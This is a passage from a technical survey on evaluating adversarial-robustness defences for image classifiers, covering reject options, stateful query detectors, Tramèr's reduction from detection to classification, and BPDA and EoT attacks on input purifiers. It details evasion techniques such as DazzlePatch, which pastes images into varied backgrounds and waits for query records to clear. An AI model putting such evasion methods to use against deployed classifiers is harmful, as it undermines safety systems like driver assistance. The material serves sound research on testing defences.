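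Palumbo and colleagues report 63.4% elsewhere for the same kind of model under L_REJ and don't explain why this differs from 45.8%. The adversarially trained baseline without a reject option scored 44.8% under AutoAttack, so rejection adds one point if 45.8% is right and almost 19 if 63.4% is right. A third figure in the paper, 56.4%, is for a network trained at a budget of 4/255 and attacked at 8/255, so it can't be used in either comparison.

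### Why AutoAttack does worse than plain PGD

Palumbo and colleagues say only that AutoAttack can't find perturbations that evade rejection. It probably fails because of the early stopping already described. This defence accepts a wrong label only if the input is at least 2/255 past the boundary, and plain PGD often gets that far by accident.

Results in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) support this explanation. Their defence, CPR (consistent prediction-based rejection), also rejects inputs near the boundary. It runs PGD from the input x to a nearby point T(x) and rejects x if the model labels the two points differently. Chen and colleagues compared AutoAttack with two other attacks. One searches for high confidence in a wrong label at x, and the other searches for high confidence in the same wrong label at both x and T(x). SVHN is a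 set of photographs of house numbers, and TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Network with CPR | AutoAttack | High confidence at x | High confidence at x and T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 60.7% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 61.5% | 57.4% | 57.2% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 71.1% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.1% |
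| MNIST, TRADES | 98.1% | 98.4% | 95.8% |

AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy with rejection on all six networks, by 1.5 to 8.2 points. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, nearly all of the difference disappears when the attack searches for a confident error, even if it ignores the rejector. On MNIST that isn't enough, and the attack has to take T(x) into account. This may be because CPR searches within a third of the perturbation budget of each input on MNIST, but within less than a fifth on the other datasets, so on MNIST it is more likely to find another label near a confident error.

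These gaps are smaller than the 13 points that Palumbo and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but they go in the same direction and come from a separate set of networks. AutoAttack therefore seems to overstate the robustness of near-boundary rejection, though by how much depends on the model.

### Giving rejection a price

So far, rejecting a perturbed image has counted as a success for the defence, however small the perturbation. Chen and colleagues show how much this can overstate robustness. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) trains a network to have low confidence on adversarial images, then rejects images below a confidence threshold. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4, it rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with rejection of 75.5%. But perturbations no larger than 0.02 could make it reject 99.3% of the test images.

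An attacker could therefore make the classifier reject almost any input. If the classifier reads speed-limit signs for a self-driving car, a person may have to take over after each rejection, which is a problem even when the classifier never gives a wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues give each rejection a loss ℓ(s) that depends on the size s of the perturbation and never rises as s grows. Rejecting a clean image costs 1, as much as a wrong label. A step loss stays at 1 up to some fraction α₀ of the budget and is zero after that. A ramp loss falls gradually, as (1 − s/ε)ᵗ. With t = 2, rejecting an image at a quarter of the budget costs 0.56, and at half the budget 0.25. The attacker chooses whichever perturbation costs the defence most, so the total robust loss is

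$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\max\big(\mathbf 1[f(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}],\;\mathbf 1[f(x+\delta)=\bot]\,\ell(\|\delta\|)\big)\Big]$$

Different applications need different losses, so they also recommend reporting a curve. For each α between 0 and 1, the curve gives the share of inputs that the defence classifies correctly under every perturbation up to αε, and either classifies correctly or rejects under larger ones up to ε. The curve runs from robust accuracy with rejection at α = 0 to ordinary robust accuracy at α = 1, where every rejection counts as an error.

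In the example with single numbers, the budget is 1 and the defence has a robust accuracy with rejection of 30%, because only ±0.8, ±0.9 and ±1.0 are safe. The figure stays at 30% up to α = 0.5, since a move of 0.5 takes 0.8 only to 0.3, which the defence still accepts. At α = 0.6 the attacker can move 0.8 to 0.2 and cause a rejection, so the figure falls to 20%. It is 10% at α = 0.7 and zero from α = 0.75 upwards.

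Chen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for two-class problems. Suppose a defence rejects everything within δε of the boundary, where δ is now a fraction between 0 and 1. If a perturbation of size αε can cause a rejection, the clean input must be within (α + δ)ε of the boundary. If a perturbation of size ε can cause an accepted error, it must go at least δε past the boundary, so the clean input must be within (1 − δ)ε of it. The defence's error at α is therefore at most the error of the same classifier, without rejection, at a budget of

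$$\epsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon,\ (1-\delta)\epsilon\}$$

When α is less than 1 − δ, this is smaller than ε, so rejection can help and cannot hurt. For larger α, rejection may hurt. A wider rejection band protects against more wrong answers but also makes it easier for an attacker to cause rejections.

### Attacks that try to cause rejection

To measure the curve, an evaluator needs attacks that cause rejections with small perturbations as well as attacks that cause accepted errors. Chen and colleagues built three of the former for CPR:

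- The low-confidence attack lowers the classifier's highest probability at x′. If the classifier is already unsure there, the defence's own search will probably find a different label.
- The consistent low-confidence attack lowers the highest probability at both x′ and T(x′).
- The disagreement attack tries each class in turn, and looks for an x′ where that class has a high probability at x′ but a low one at T(x′).

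T(x′) is the result of several PGD steps and has no simple formula to differentiate. The disagreement attack therefore runs the real search when evaluating the defence but uses a simple approximation of the search when computing gradients. The final evaluation combines all the attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds.

No single attack was reliable. The MNIST network with standard adversarial training had an accuracy of 65.8% at α = 1 under the disagreement attack, but 12.3% under the consistent low-confidence attack. An evaluator who used only the disagreement attack would have overstated this network's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On the TRADES network, however, the disagreement attack was the strongest and reduced accuracy to 0.4%.

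The table compares three defences at the usual budgets, with all the attacks combined. In the α = 0.05 columns, a rejection counts as an error if the perturbation is at most 5% of the budget.

| Defence | MNIST, α = 0 | MNIST, α = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, α = 0 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 83.2% | 7.4% | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 91.6% | 91.5% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
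| Adversarial training with CPR | 96.1% | 96.1% | 56.7% | 56.7% |

On CIFAR-10, 5% of the budget was enough to make CCAT fail on every image. That is less than half of one brightness level, too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. The other two defences' results hardly changed. CPR also did better than a confidence threshold at budgets larger than those used in training. At a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, the network with a confidence threshold had no robust accuracy, while the one with CPR kept about 90%.

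CPR still rejects many images with larger perturbations, especially on MNIST. This is why it did worse there than several other defences under the ramp loss with t = 2. Its total robust loss with the adversarially trained network was 0.133, compared with 0.097 for the same network with a confidence threshold. Whether CPR is the better choice depends on how harmful a rejection is. CPR also needs ten to twenty extra forward and backward passes for every input it labels.

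### Defences that check the query history

The rejectors above use only the current input. A stateful defence also keeps a record of earlier queries and flags an input if it seems to be part of a search for an adversarial image. This is meant to stop black-box attacks such as Square Attack, which send many slightly different versions of the same image, but not transfer attacks.

*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues) tested three recent stateful defences. OARS, an attack that changes its queries in response to detections, had a reported success rate of 0% against all three.

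GWAD looks for patterns in the changes between consecutive queries. Its designers had not tested it under the ℓ∞ norm, where the ordinary Square Attack defeated it. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries. Most of these perturbations exceeded GWAD's original ℓ2 limit, so a budget of 0.01 is a fairer test. At that budget, 63.7% of the images were both adversarial and within the ℓ2 limit.

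QPA groups similar queries into graphs and looks for suspicious graphs. The choice of norm also affected how often Square Attack succeeded against QPA. On 200 ImageNet images, it succeeded 1% of the time under ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, but 32.5% of the time under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Changing 150 squares per query instead of one raised the ℓ∞ success rate to 59.5%.

AdvQDet was much harder to beat. It uses an image encoder to compare each query with all the earlier ones, and usually detects an attack by the third query. OARS never succeeded against AdvQDet because it had no undetected queries left to learn from. The standard Square Attack succeeded on 4.5% of images, always on the first query, when there were no earlier queries to compare it with.

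Ali and colleagues therefore designed DazzlePatch, an attack that cuts out the centre of the target image, pastes it into a different background photograph for every query, and perturbs only the centre. The queries then look different enough that AdvQDet misses more than half of them. At the end, the attack puts the original border back, so the final image is within the budget.

The border can change the classifier's answer, so an image that is only just adversarial may stop being adversarial when the border returns. DazzlePatch therefore keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label after the label flips. It succeeded on 21% of images in one run with this step, and on 13.5% without it.

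Restarts also helped. A defence can't store queries forever (QPA, for example, clears its records every 24 hours), so an attacker can wait for the records to be cleared and start again with a different random seed. After nine restarts, DazzlePatch had succeeded on 39% of images at a budget of 0.05, the budget AdvQDet's designers used. The highest success rate, 75.5%, took 21 restarts and a budget of 0.09. Both budgets are well above the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, so AdvQDet offers some protection against black-box attacks, but far less than the complete protection its designers reported. Adding random cropping and resizing of each input to AdvQDet reduced the 39% success rate to 21.5%.

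AdvQDet also falsely flags ordinary images that look alike. With a similarity threshold of 0.90, it flagged 90.7% of the signs showing a speed limit of 30 in a dataset of German traffic signs. Raising the threshold to 0.95 lowered this to 31.8%. AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored label of the most similar earlier image, so a driver-assistance system that used it could receive the wrong speed limit without any attack.

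## Testing a detection claim against classifiers at half the perturbation size

Attacking a detector well is difficult, and many evaluators have got it wrong. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* offers a quicker test that needs no attack on the detector. Tramèr proved that any selective classifier with a given robust accuracy at a budget of ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier, with no reject option, that has at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2. Researchers know much more about how robust ordinary classifiers are, so if a detector's reported score implies a classifier far better than any that exists, the score is probably wrong.

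### Building a classifier from a detector

Let f_det be the selective classifier, d the distance that defines the budget, and x̂ an input that an attacker may have perturbed. The new classifier labels x̂ as follows:

1. It runs f_det on x̂. If f_det gives a label, the new classifier outputs that label.
2. If f_det rejects x̂, the new classifier searches for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that f_det accepts, and outputs the label of x′.
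3. If no such input exists, it outputs a random label.

In the earlier example with single numbers, suppose the budget is 1 and f_det rejects anything within 0.5 of zero. An attacker with half the budget can move the clean input from 0.6 to 0.1, which f_det rejects. The new classifier then searches from −0.4 to 0.6. In that range, f_det accepts only numbers between 0.5 and 0.6 and labels them all "positive", so the new classifier gives the right answer.

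The proof that this always works is short. Suppose f_det is robust on a clean input x with label y. It therefore labels x correctly, and it either rejects or labels as y every input within ε of x. The attacker picks some x̂ within ε/2 of x. If f_det accepts x̂, its label must be y. If f_det rejects x̂, the search will find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f_det accepts it. The search may return a different input x′, but by the triangle inequality

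$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

So x′ is also within ε of x, and since f_det accepts it, its label must be y.

The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every input where f_det was robust at ε. Its clean accuracy is at least as high, because it gives the same label as f_det on every clean input that f_det accepts. It needs extra computation to label each input, but no new training data.

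Some known limits on classifiers therefore also apply to detectors. For certain tasks, for example, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some budget ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then have low robust accuracy with rejection at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) applies the theorem to model stealing, which means training a copy of a model on that model's answers. A defender might try to flag queries that don't look like ordinary inputs, but doing this robustly with knowledge of the labels would again imply robust classification.

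### The converse, and error-correcting codes

Tramèr also proved a result in the other direction, starting from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The defender adds near-boundary rejection with a radius of ε/2, so the detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of it.

Suppose the classifier is robust at ε/2 on x, so it gives every input within ε/2 of x the correct label y. The detector then accepts x and labels it correctly. If an attacker moves x to some x̂ up to ε away, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels that point y. The detector accepts x̂ only if x̂ has the same label as the halfway point, so it cannot accept x̂ with a wrong label.

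The detector is less accurate than the classifier on clean inputs because it rejects every clean input near the boundary. Its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, a classifier with 92% clean accuracy and 79% robust accuracy would give a detector that answers correctly on 79% of clean inputs.

Tramèr states both results for any metric, but the converse holds only if the halfway point exists. It always exists under a norm such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2. But if distance is the number of changed pixels, two images that differ in a single pixel have no image halfway between them, so the converse fails at a budget of one pixel.

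The factor of two also appears in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither 000 nor 111. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit. If the sender transmitted 000, one flip could produce 001, which is still closest to 000, but two flips could produce 011, which is closer to 111. In Tramèr's construction, a clean image corresponds to a valid message and the perturbation corresponds to noise.

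The factor is exactly two only if the defence can reject any perturbed input without penalty. The converse is the special case α = 0, δ = ½ of a formula that Chen and colleagues proved for two-class problems. They also show that their bound is tight, meaning that for some data no selective classifier can do better. If the defence must answer correctly under perturbations up to αε and may reject only larger ones, Tramèr's argument gives a classifier that is robust at (1 + α)ε/2 under any norm. The search in step 2 then only needs to extend (1 − α)ε/2 from x̂. At α = 1 the two perturbation sizes are equal, and a reject option gives no advantage.

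### Turning the theorem into a check

Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that an ordinary classifier has 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The second is that a detector has 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255. In 2022 most specialists would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. The second is harder to judge directly, but it implies the first if we ignore the computation needed. Readers can therefore check a detection claim by comparing the detector's robust accuracy with rejection at ε to the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at ε/2.

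Many papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy with rejection. If they give error rates at a fixed threshold, a reader can still work out a lower bound on what they are claiming:

$$\text{robust accuracy with rejection}\;\ge\;1-(\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}+\text{clean error})$$

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that the detector rejects, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of adversarial images that it accepts. The clean error is the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels. The sum counts an image more than once if it has more than one of these faults, so the claim may be stronger than the bound suggests. A paper that reports only a score averaged over all thresholds doesn't give enough information for this calculation.

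False positives are easy to leave out. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) combines a detector with an adversarially trained classifier, and counts an attack as stopped if the classifier is still right or the detector flags the image. If the classifier is right on 50% of adversarial images and the detector flags 80% of them, the combined figure is between 80% and 100%, or exactly 90% if the two are independent. This figure doesn't account for errors on clean images, so it can be used in the check only after subtracting the false-positive rate and the clean error.

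One of Tramèr's cases is a CIFAR-10 detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019. Its results imply a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. If that is right, there should be a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45, but the best one available to Tramèr reached 30%.

The other case is a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, who had tested it with an attack designed for it. On MNIST they reported a false-negative rate of at most 5% and a false-positive rate of at most 20%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 74% at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace a "3" with an ordinary picture of an "8". The defence can't both label that picture "8" when it is a clean image and reject it or label it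 "3" when it is a perturbed "3". Tramèr's comparison classifier had a robust accuracy of 0% at half the budget.

The same reasoning shows that the evaluation in the twenty-number example was wrong. There, an attack that stopped on crossing zero gave the defence a score of 80% at a budget of 1. If that were right, some classifier would score 80% at a budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that budget can move both 0.3 and −0.3 to zero. A classifier can give zero only one label, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two. The same applies to each of the five pairs from ±0.1 to ±0.5, so under attack every classifier misclassifies at least five of the twenty inputs and scores at most 75%.

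The ceiling is lower than that, because any positive and negative number at most 1 apart, such as 0.2 and −0.7, conflict in the same way. With all these conflicts counted, the best possible classifier scores 55%. An evaluator with a slightly better attack might have reported 50%, which passes the check even though the defence's true score is 30%.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers better than the best available. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

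| Budget ε | Detector's implied accuracy at ε | Comparison classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| ℓ2, 2.9 (Miller and colleagues) | at least 75% | 30% |
| ℓ2, 4.0 (Raghuram and colleagues) | at least 56% | 10% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 (*The Odds are Odd*) | at least 66% | 79% |
| ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
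| ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

Tramèr describes the 12 implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most of them, but three exceed the comparison figure by only 2, 4 and 7 points, and a somewhat better classifier could close those gaps. The comparison is also less reliable at unusual budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that many papers test at a single budget, typically 8/255, so there are few published results for others, such as an ℓ2 budget of 1.45. Tramèr had to attack existing adversarially trained networks at the budgets needed. A network trained for a larger budget might have done better, though this is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points.

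The detector that passed on CIFAR-10 was *The Odds are Odd*, which the 2020 attack described earlier had already broken completely. It passed because its 66% at 8/255 was plausible next to 79% at 4/255. A score can therefore pass the check and still be wrong, although one that fails needs an explanation.

None of the papers behind the 12 suspicious results claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. Tramèr compares this to one of Scott Aaronson's warning signs for a mistaken mathematical proof: the method would also prove something much stronger that the authors never discuss. Many of the detectors were simple statistical tests on a network's internal features, and similarly simple ideas had already failed to make classifiers robust.

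### Certified defences and a fast approximation

The robust accuracy of a certified defence is proved, so comparing certified defences tests the factor of two without depending on the strength of an attack. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier from 2020 had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector from 2021 had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255.

This agreement is striking, but it is based on only two pairs of numbers. Tramèr also warns that the theorem is less informative for certified defences, because unlimited computation would clearly help to certify a classifier. One could in principle check every image within the budget, so it wouldn't be surprising if a detector implied a better but slower certified classifier.

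A certified classifier can also serve as a fast version of the converse's detector by rejecting any input around which it can't prove that the label is constant. It will reject some clean inputs unnecessarily, because a proof can fail even where the classifier is robust. The margin-based detector of Zhang and colleagues works similarly. They found that training the classifier on adversarial images or on images with random noise improved detection without changing the detector, as expected from the converse.

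Palumbo and colleagues based their defence, which rejects inputs near the decision boundary, on the converse, but used a PGD search instead of the exact one. They compared networks with this reject option at a perturbation size of 8/255 to plain networks at 4/255.

| Dataset and network | Plain, 8/255 | Plain, 4/255 | With rejection, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
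| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 42.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

Each plain network was trained at the perturbation size used to attack it, and the networks with rejection were trained at 4/255. At 8/255, rejection adds between 9 and 17 points, almost exactly what the plain networks gain when the perturbation size is halved to 4/255.

All these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, computed using PGD with a rejection-aware loss for the networks that can reject, so agreement to a tenth of a point is partly luck. PGD can greatly overstate robustness even for plain networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that its own training method reaches 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255. Still, the pattern holds for all three of Palumbo and colleagues' networks, and it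 suggests that rejection is useful in practice, though no more than the theorem allows.

The comparison also helps to choose between the paper's conflicting scores of 63.4% and 45.8%. A plain ResNet-20 reaches 56.4% at 4/255, which is above the lower score and seven points below the higher one. The theorem doesn't rule out 63.4%, since larger classifiers exceed that at 4/255, but the lower score is more believable for such a small network.

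### Where the check is weaker

The proof requires the triangle inequality, and some kinds of attack have no suitable distance. An adversarial patch, for example, can change the pixels in one small region of an image by any amount. Suppose one patch turns x into x̂ and another patch, in the opposite corner, turns x̂ into x′. No single small patch turns x into x′, so the defence may not be robust to the combined change, and the proof fails.

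The proof also assumes that f_det stays the same while the new classifier queries it at different points. A transductive defence changes with the inputs it receives, so the check doesn't directly apply to it.

A more general objection is that the implied classifier is extremely slow. Step 2 searches all the inputs near x̂, and no known method can do this reliably for a neural network in a reasonable time. Perhaps slow classifiers can be much more robust than the ones people build, in which case beating the best practical classifier would prove little.

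Tramèr replies that robustness seems to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but the trained classifiers still make errors on new images. For one artificial classification task, researchers have proved that greater robustness requires more data, no matter how much computation is available. The implied classifier has no more data than the detector, and it uses its extra computation only after training, when it labels inputs.

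Later work complicates this reply a little. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 million synthetic images and raised the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 71% to 74%. So developers can use computation to produce data that improves robustness. But training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations for a gain of three percentage points, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰. Computation near the present scale is therefore a poor explanation for the largest gaps in Tramèr's survey.

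A faster reduction would remove the objection. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that detection and what it calls mitigation are equivalent for classification. The reduction is efficient and puts no limit on the size of the perturbation. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender compares the mitigating defence's labels with the original model's and flags the inputs if too many labels differ. This works because an image has only one correct label, so it doesn't extend to text generation, where two good answers may differ.

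However, their mitigating defence may also flag inputs instead of answering them correctly, so a detector becomes one by returning the model's label along with its flag. The result therefore doesn't provide a fast way to turn a detector into a classifier that always answers. Tramèr thought such a method implausible, at least with this kind of construction.

### Keeping the comparison up to date

The comparison figure also rises as classifiers improve, so the 79% from 2021 is no longer a safe benchmark for claims at 8/255. It has no obvious replacement, because RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 and few papers report results at 4/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 62.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255, but for a fast training method that doesn't aim for the highest possible accuracy. RobustBench's top network scores 73.71% at 8/255 and 93.68%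 on clean images, so its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between the two. If it is in the upper half of that range, a detector with 80% at 8/255 would no longer look suspicious.

Some of the older verdicts don't depend on the exact figure. The detector with at least 96% at 4/255 implies a classifier with 96% at 2/255, which is higher than the clean accuracy of the top RobustBench network. Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the images that AutoAttack produces against their best network no longer look like their original class to people. If they are right, a claim of 95% at 16/255 for a CIFAR-10 detector will remain hard to believe even as classifiers improve.

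The comparison classifier's robustness can also be overstated. AutoAttack overstates the robustness of MeanSparse on CIFAR-100, as it does on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists its CIFAR-100 accuracy as 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the best known attack. An inflated benchmark makes the check too lenient, so the comparison should use the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. An evaluator who can't find a published figure for ε/2 can attack the best public classifier at that budget, as Tramèr did. An ordinary attack such as AutoAttack is enough for this, because the comparison classifier doesn't adapt at test time or reject inputs.

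## Defences that adapt to each input, and why standard attacks misjudge them

Some defences label every image but change either the image or the classifier at test time. Those that change the image use a purifier g to try to remove the perturbation before the classifier f labels the result, so the output is f(g(x)). The purifier may be a generative model trained on clean images, or a short optimisation that looks for a nearby image with some desirable property, such as getting the same label after cropping or flipping. Other defences adjust the classifier, for instance by correcting its activations (the values that its inner layers compute) to make them more like those for clean images.

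In both designs, the procedure is still a single function from image to label, though often a randomised one. An attacker who could differentiate this function could run PGD on it as on any other classifier. But it contains an inner optimisation or a long chain of repeated steps, and it is hard to compute a useful gradient through either.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

Some purifiers contain steps with no useful derivative. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers. A tiny change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero.

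Repeating a step many times can make the gradient unreliable even when every step has a derivative. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, and the product can shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously. Suppose a purifier moves a pixel value halfway towards the nearer of two typical values, 100 and 140, and does this 20 times. It turns 116 into almost exactly 100. Each step halves the effect of a change to the input, so raising the input by 1 raises the output by about a millionth. But an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise the input to 121, which the purifier turns into almost exactly 140. The gradient at 116 hardly reflects this jump. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would still be useful if it were accurate. In a real network, however, rounding errors can be larger than the gradient itself.

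Randomness makes the gradient differ from run to run. Attacks can also be slow, because they may have to run the defence thousands of times per image. The nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested took between 2 and 518 times as long as the static model to label an image. Designers often save time by attacking the static model and submitting the resulting images to the full defence. If they use AutoAttack on a robust static model, most of the images it returns are clean, because of the output rules described earlier.

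### BPDA: an approximate backward pass

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced the standard way around a step that has no useful derivative. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards but replaces the awkward part when computing gradients. In the simplest version, the attacker does the following:

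1. Run the purifier on the current image x to get z = g(x).
2. Run the classifier on z and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z.
4. Change x in the direction of that gradient, as if the purifier had returned x unchanged.

In symbols,

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The exact gradient would also include the derivative of g, which BPDA treats as 1. In the example, the purifier turns 116 into 100. If the loss rises with the pixel value at 100, BPDA raises the input to 118, 120 and then 122, and the purifier's output jumps to 140.

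BPDA replaces the purifier only on the backward pass. PixelDefend, an early purifier, uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to about 8/255, and BPDA reduced this to 9%. When Athalye and colleagues also replaced the purifier on the forward pass, the attack failed completely.

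BPDA also works on defences that adjust the classifier. The attacker lets the defence choose its corrections, treats them as constants, and takes the gradient through the final classification only. Croce and colleagues did this to the closed-loop control defence, whose designers had argued that such attacks were infeasible. At a budget of 2/255, its accuracy was 34.5% on adversarial images transferred from the static model, 9.5% under PGD with BPDA, and 5.6% under APGD with BPDA.

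The approximation is good when the purifier changes the image only slightly, and gets worse as the purifier changes it more. If the loss in the example were high at 140 but fell slightly just above 100, BPDA would move the input down, away from the error.

### EoT: averaging over the randomness

For random defences, attackers use Expectation over Transformation (EoT). Instead of raising the loss for one random run, the attack raises the average loss over all of them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k runs with different random choices r₁, ..., r_k:

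$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(F_r(x),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(F_{r_i}(x),y\big)$$

where F_r is the whole defence with random choices r. For one pixel, five runs might give gradients of 0.06, −0.03, 0.04, −0.02 and 0.05. An attack that used a single run would move the pixel the wrong way two times out of five. The average is 0.02, so EoT raises the pixel's value. The price is k times as much computation per step.

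Athalye and colleagues used EoT against a defence that randomly resizes and pads each ImageNet image. Its designers had dismissed an attack that accounted for many random choices as computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. EoT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

An attacker can combine the two methods by running BPDA several times per step and averaging the results. Papers usually write this as BPDA+EoT.

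### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues chose nine recent defences and looked for the best attack on each. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the budget is 2/255.

| Defence | What it changes | Inference time | Reported | Re-measured | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Activations | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
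| Closed-loop control | Activations | 59× | 50% (34.5% when rebuilt) | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Hedge defence | Image | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversaries | Image | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Label-consistency purifier | Image | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | Image | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-purifier | Image | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purifier | Image | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
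| ADP | Image | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Every reported figure was too high. Five of the defences use an adversarially trained static model that is already robust, and none of the five improved on it. Four did worse, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, though with about 1,000 test images the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

The other four defences had static models with little or no robustness, and all four improved on them. Croce and colleagues call these improvements minor, which is fair for three of the defences but not for ADP, where robust accuracy rose from 0.0% to 33.7%. ADP adds noise to the image and removes it with a trained denoising network, repeats this ten times, then averages the classifier's outputs. Its designers had reported a higher figure using BPDA+EoT, although every step of the purifier has a usable derivative. The 33.7% figure comes from differentiating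 through the whole purifier and averaging over 200 random runs per step.

Testing the contrastive purifier on images transferred from the static model overstated its robustness. It scored 67.0% on AutoAttack images and 63.9% on APGD images from that model, but 58.4% under a direct attack with BPDA and EoT. The purifier also compares each image with others in the batch, so its output for an image doesn't depend strictly on that image alone.

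### SODEF

SODEF, described earlier, uses a differential-equation layer. The layer treats the image's features as the starting point of a process that should settle at a stable point, so that a small perturbation dies away. Under transferred AutoAttack, SODEF appeared to gain seven points over the static model, but under transferred APGD it scored slightly lower than the static model. The pattern was the same at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where SODEF scored 66.8% under AutoAttack and 58.2% under APGD, compared with 59.1% for the static model.

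The original SODEF evaluation had also run AutoAttack directly on the full defence, using gradients from the adjoint method. This method computes the gradient of a differential equation's solution by solving a second differential equation backwards. It needs little memory because it doesn't store the intermediate steps, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, repeated the attack with ordinary backpropagation through the solver. With this more accurate gradient, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 49.28%, down from 57.76% with the adjoint method and more than four points below the static model's accuracy.

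### A purifier that checks for consistent labels

Shi, Holtz and Mishne's defence searches near each input for an image whose two altered copies, such as a crop and a flip, get similar outputs from the classifier. It runs five optimisation steps at each of eleven purification budgets and keeps the image with the most consistent outputs. This takes 110 forward and backward passes before the classifier labels the image.

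The designers reported 51.0%, measured with images from a one-step attack on the static model. In their tests, the one-step attack was often stronger than PGD. That is a warning sign, because a multi-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack.

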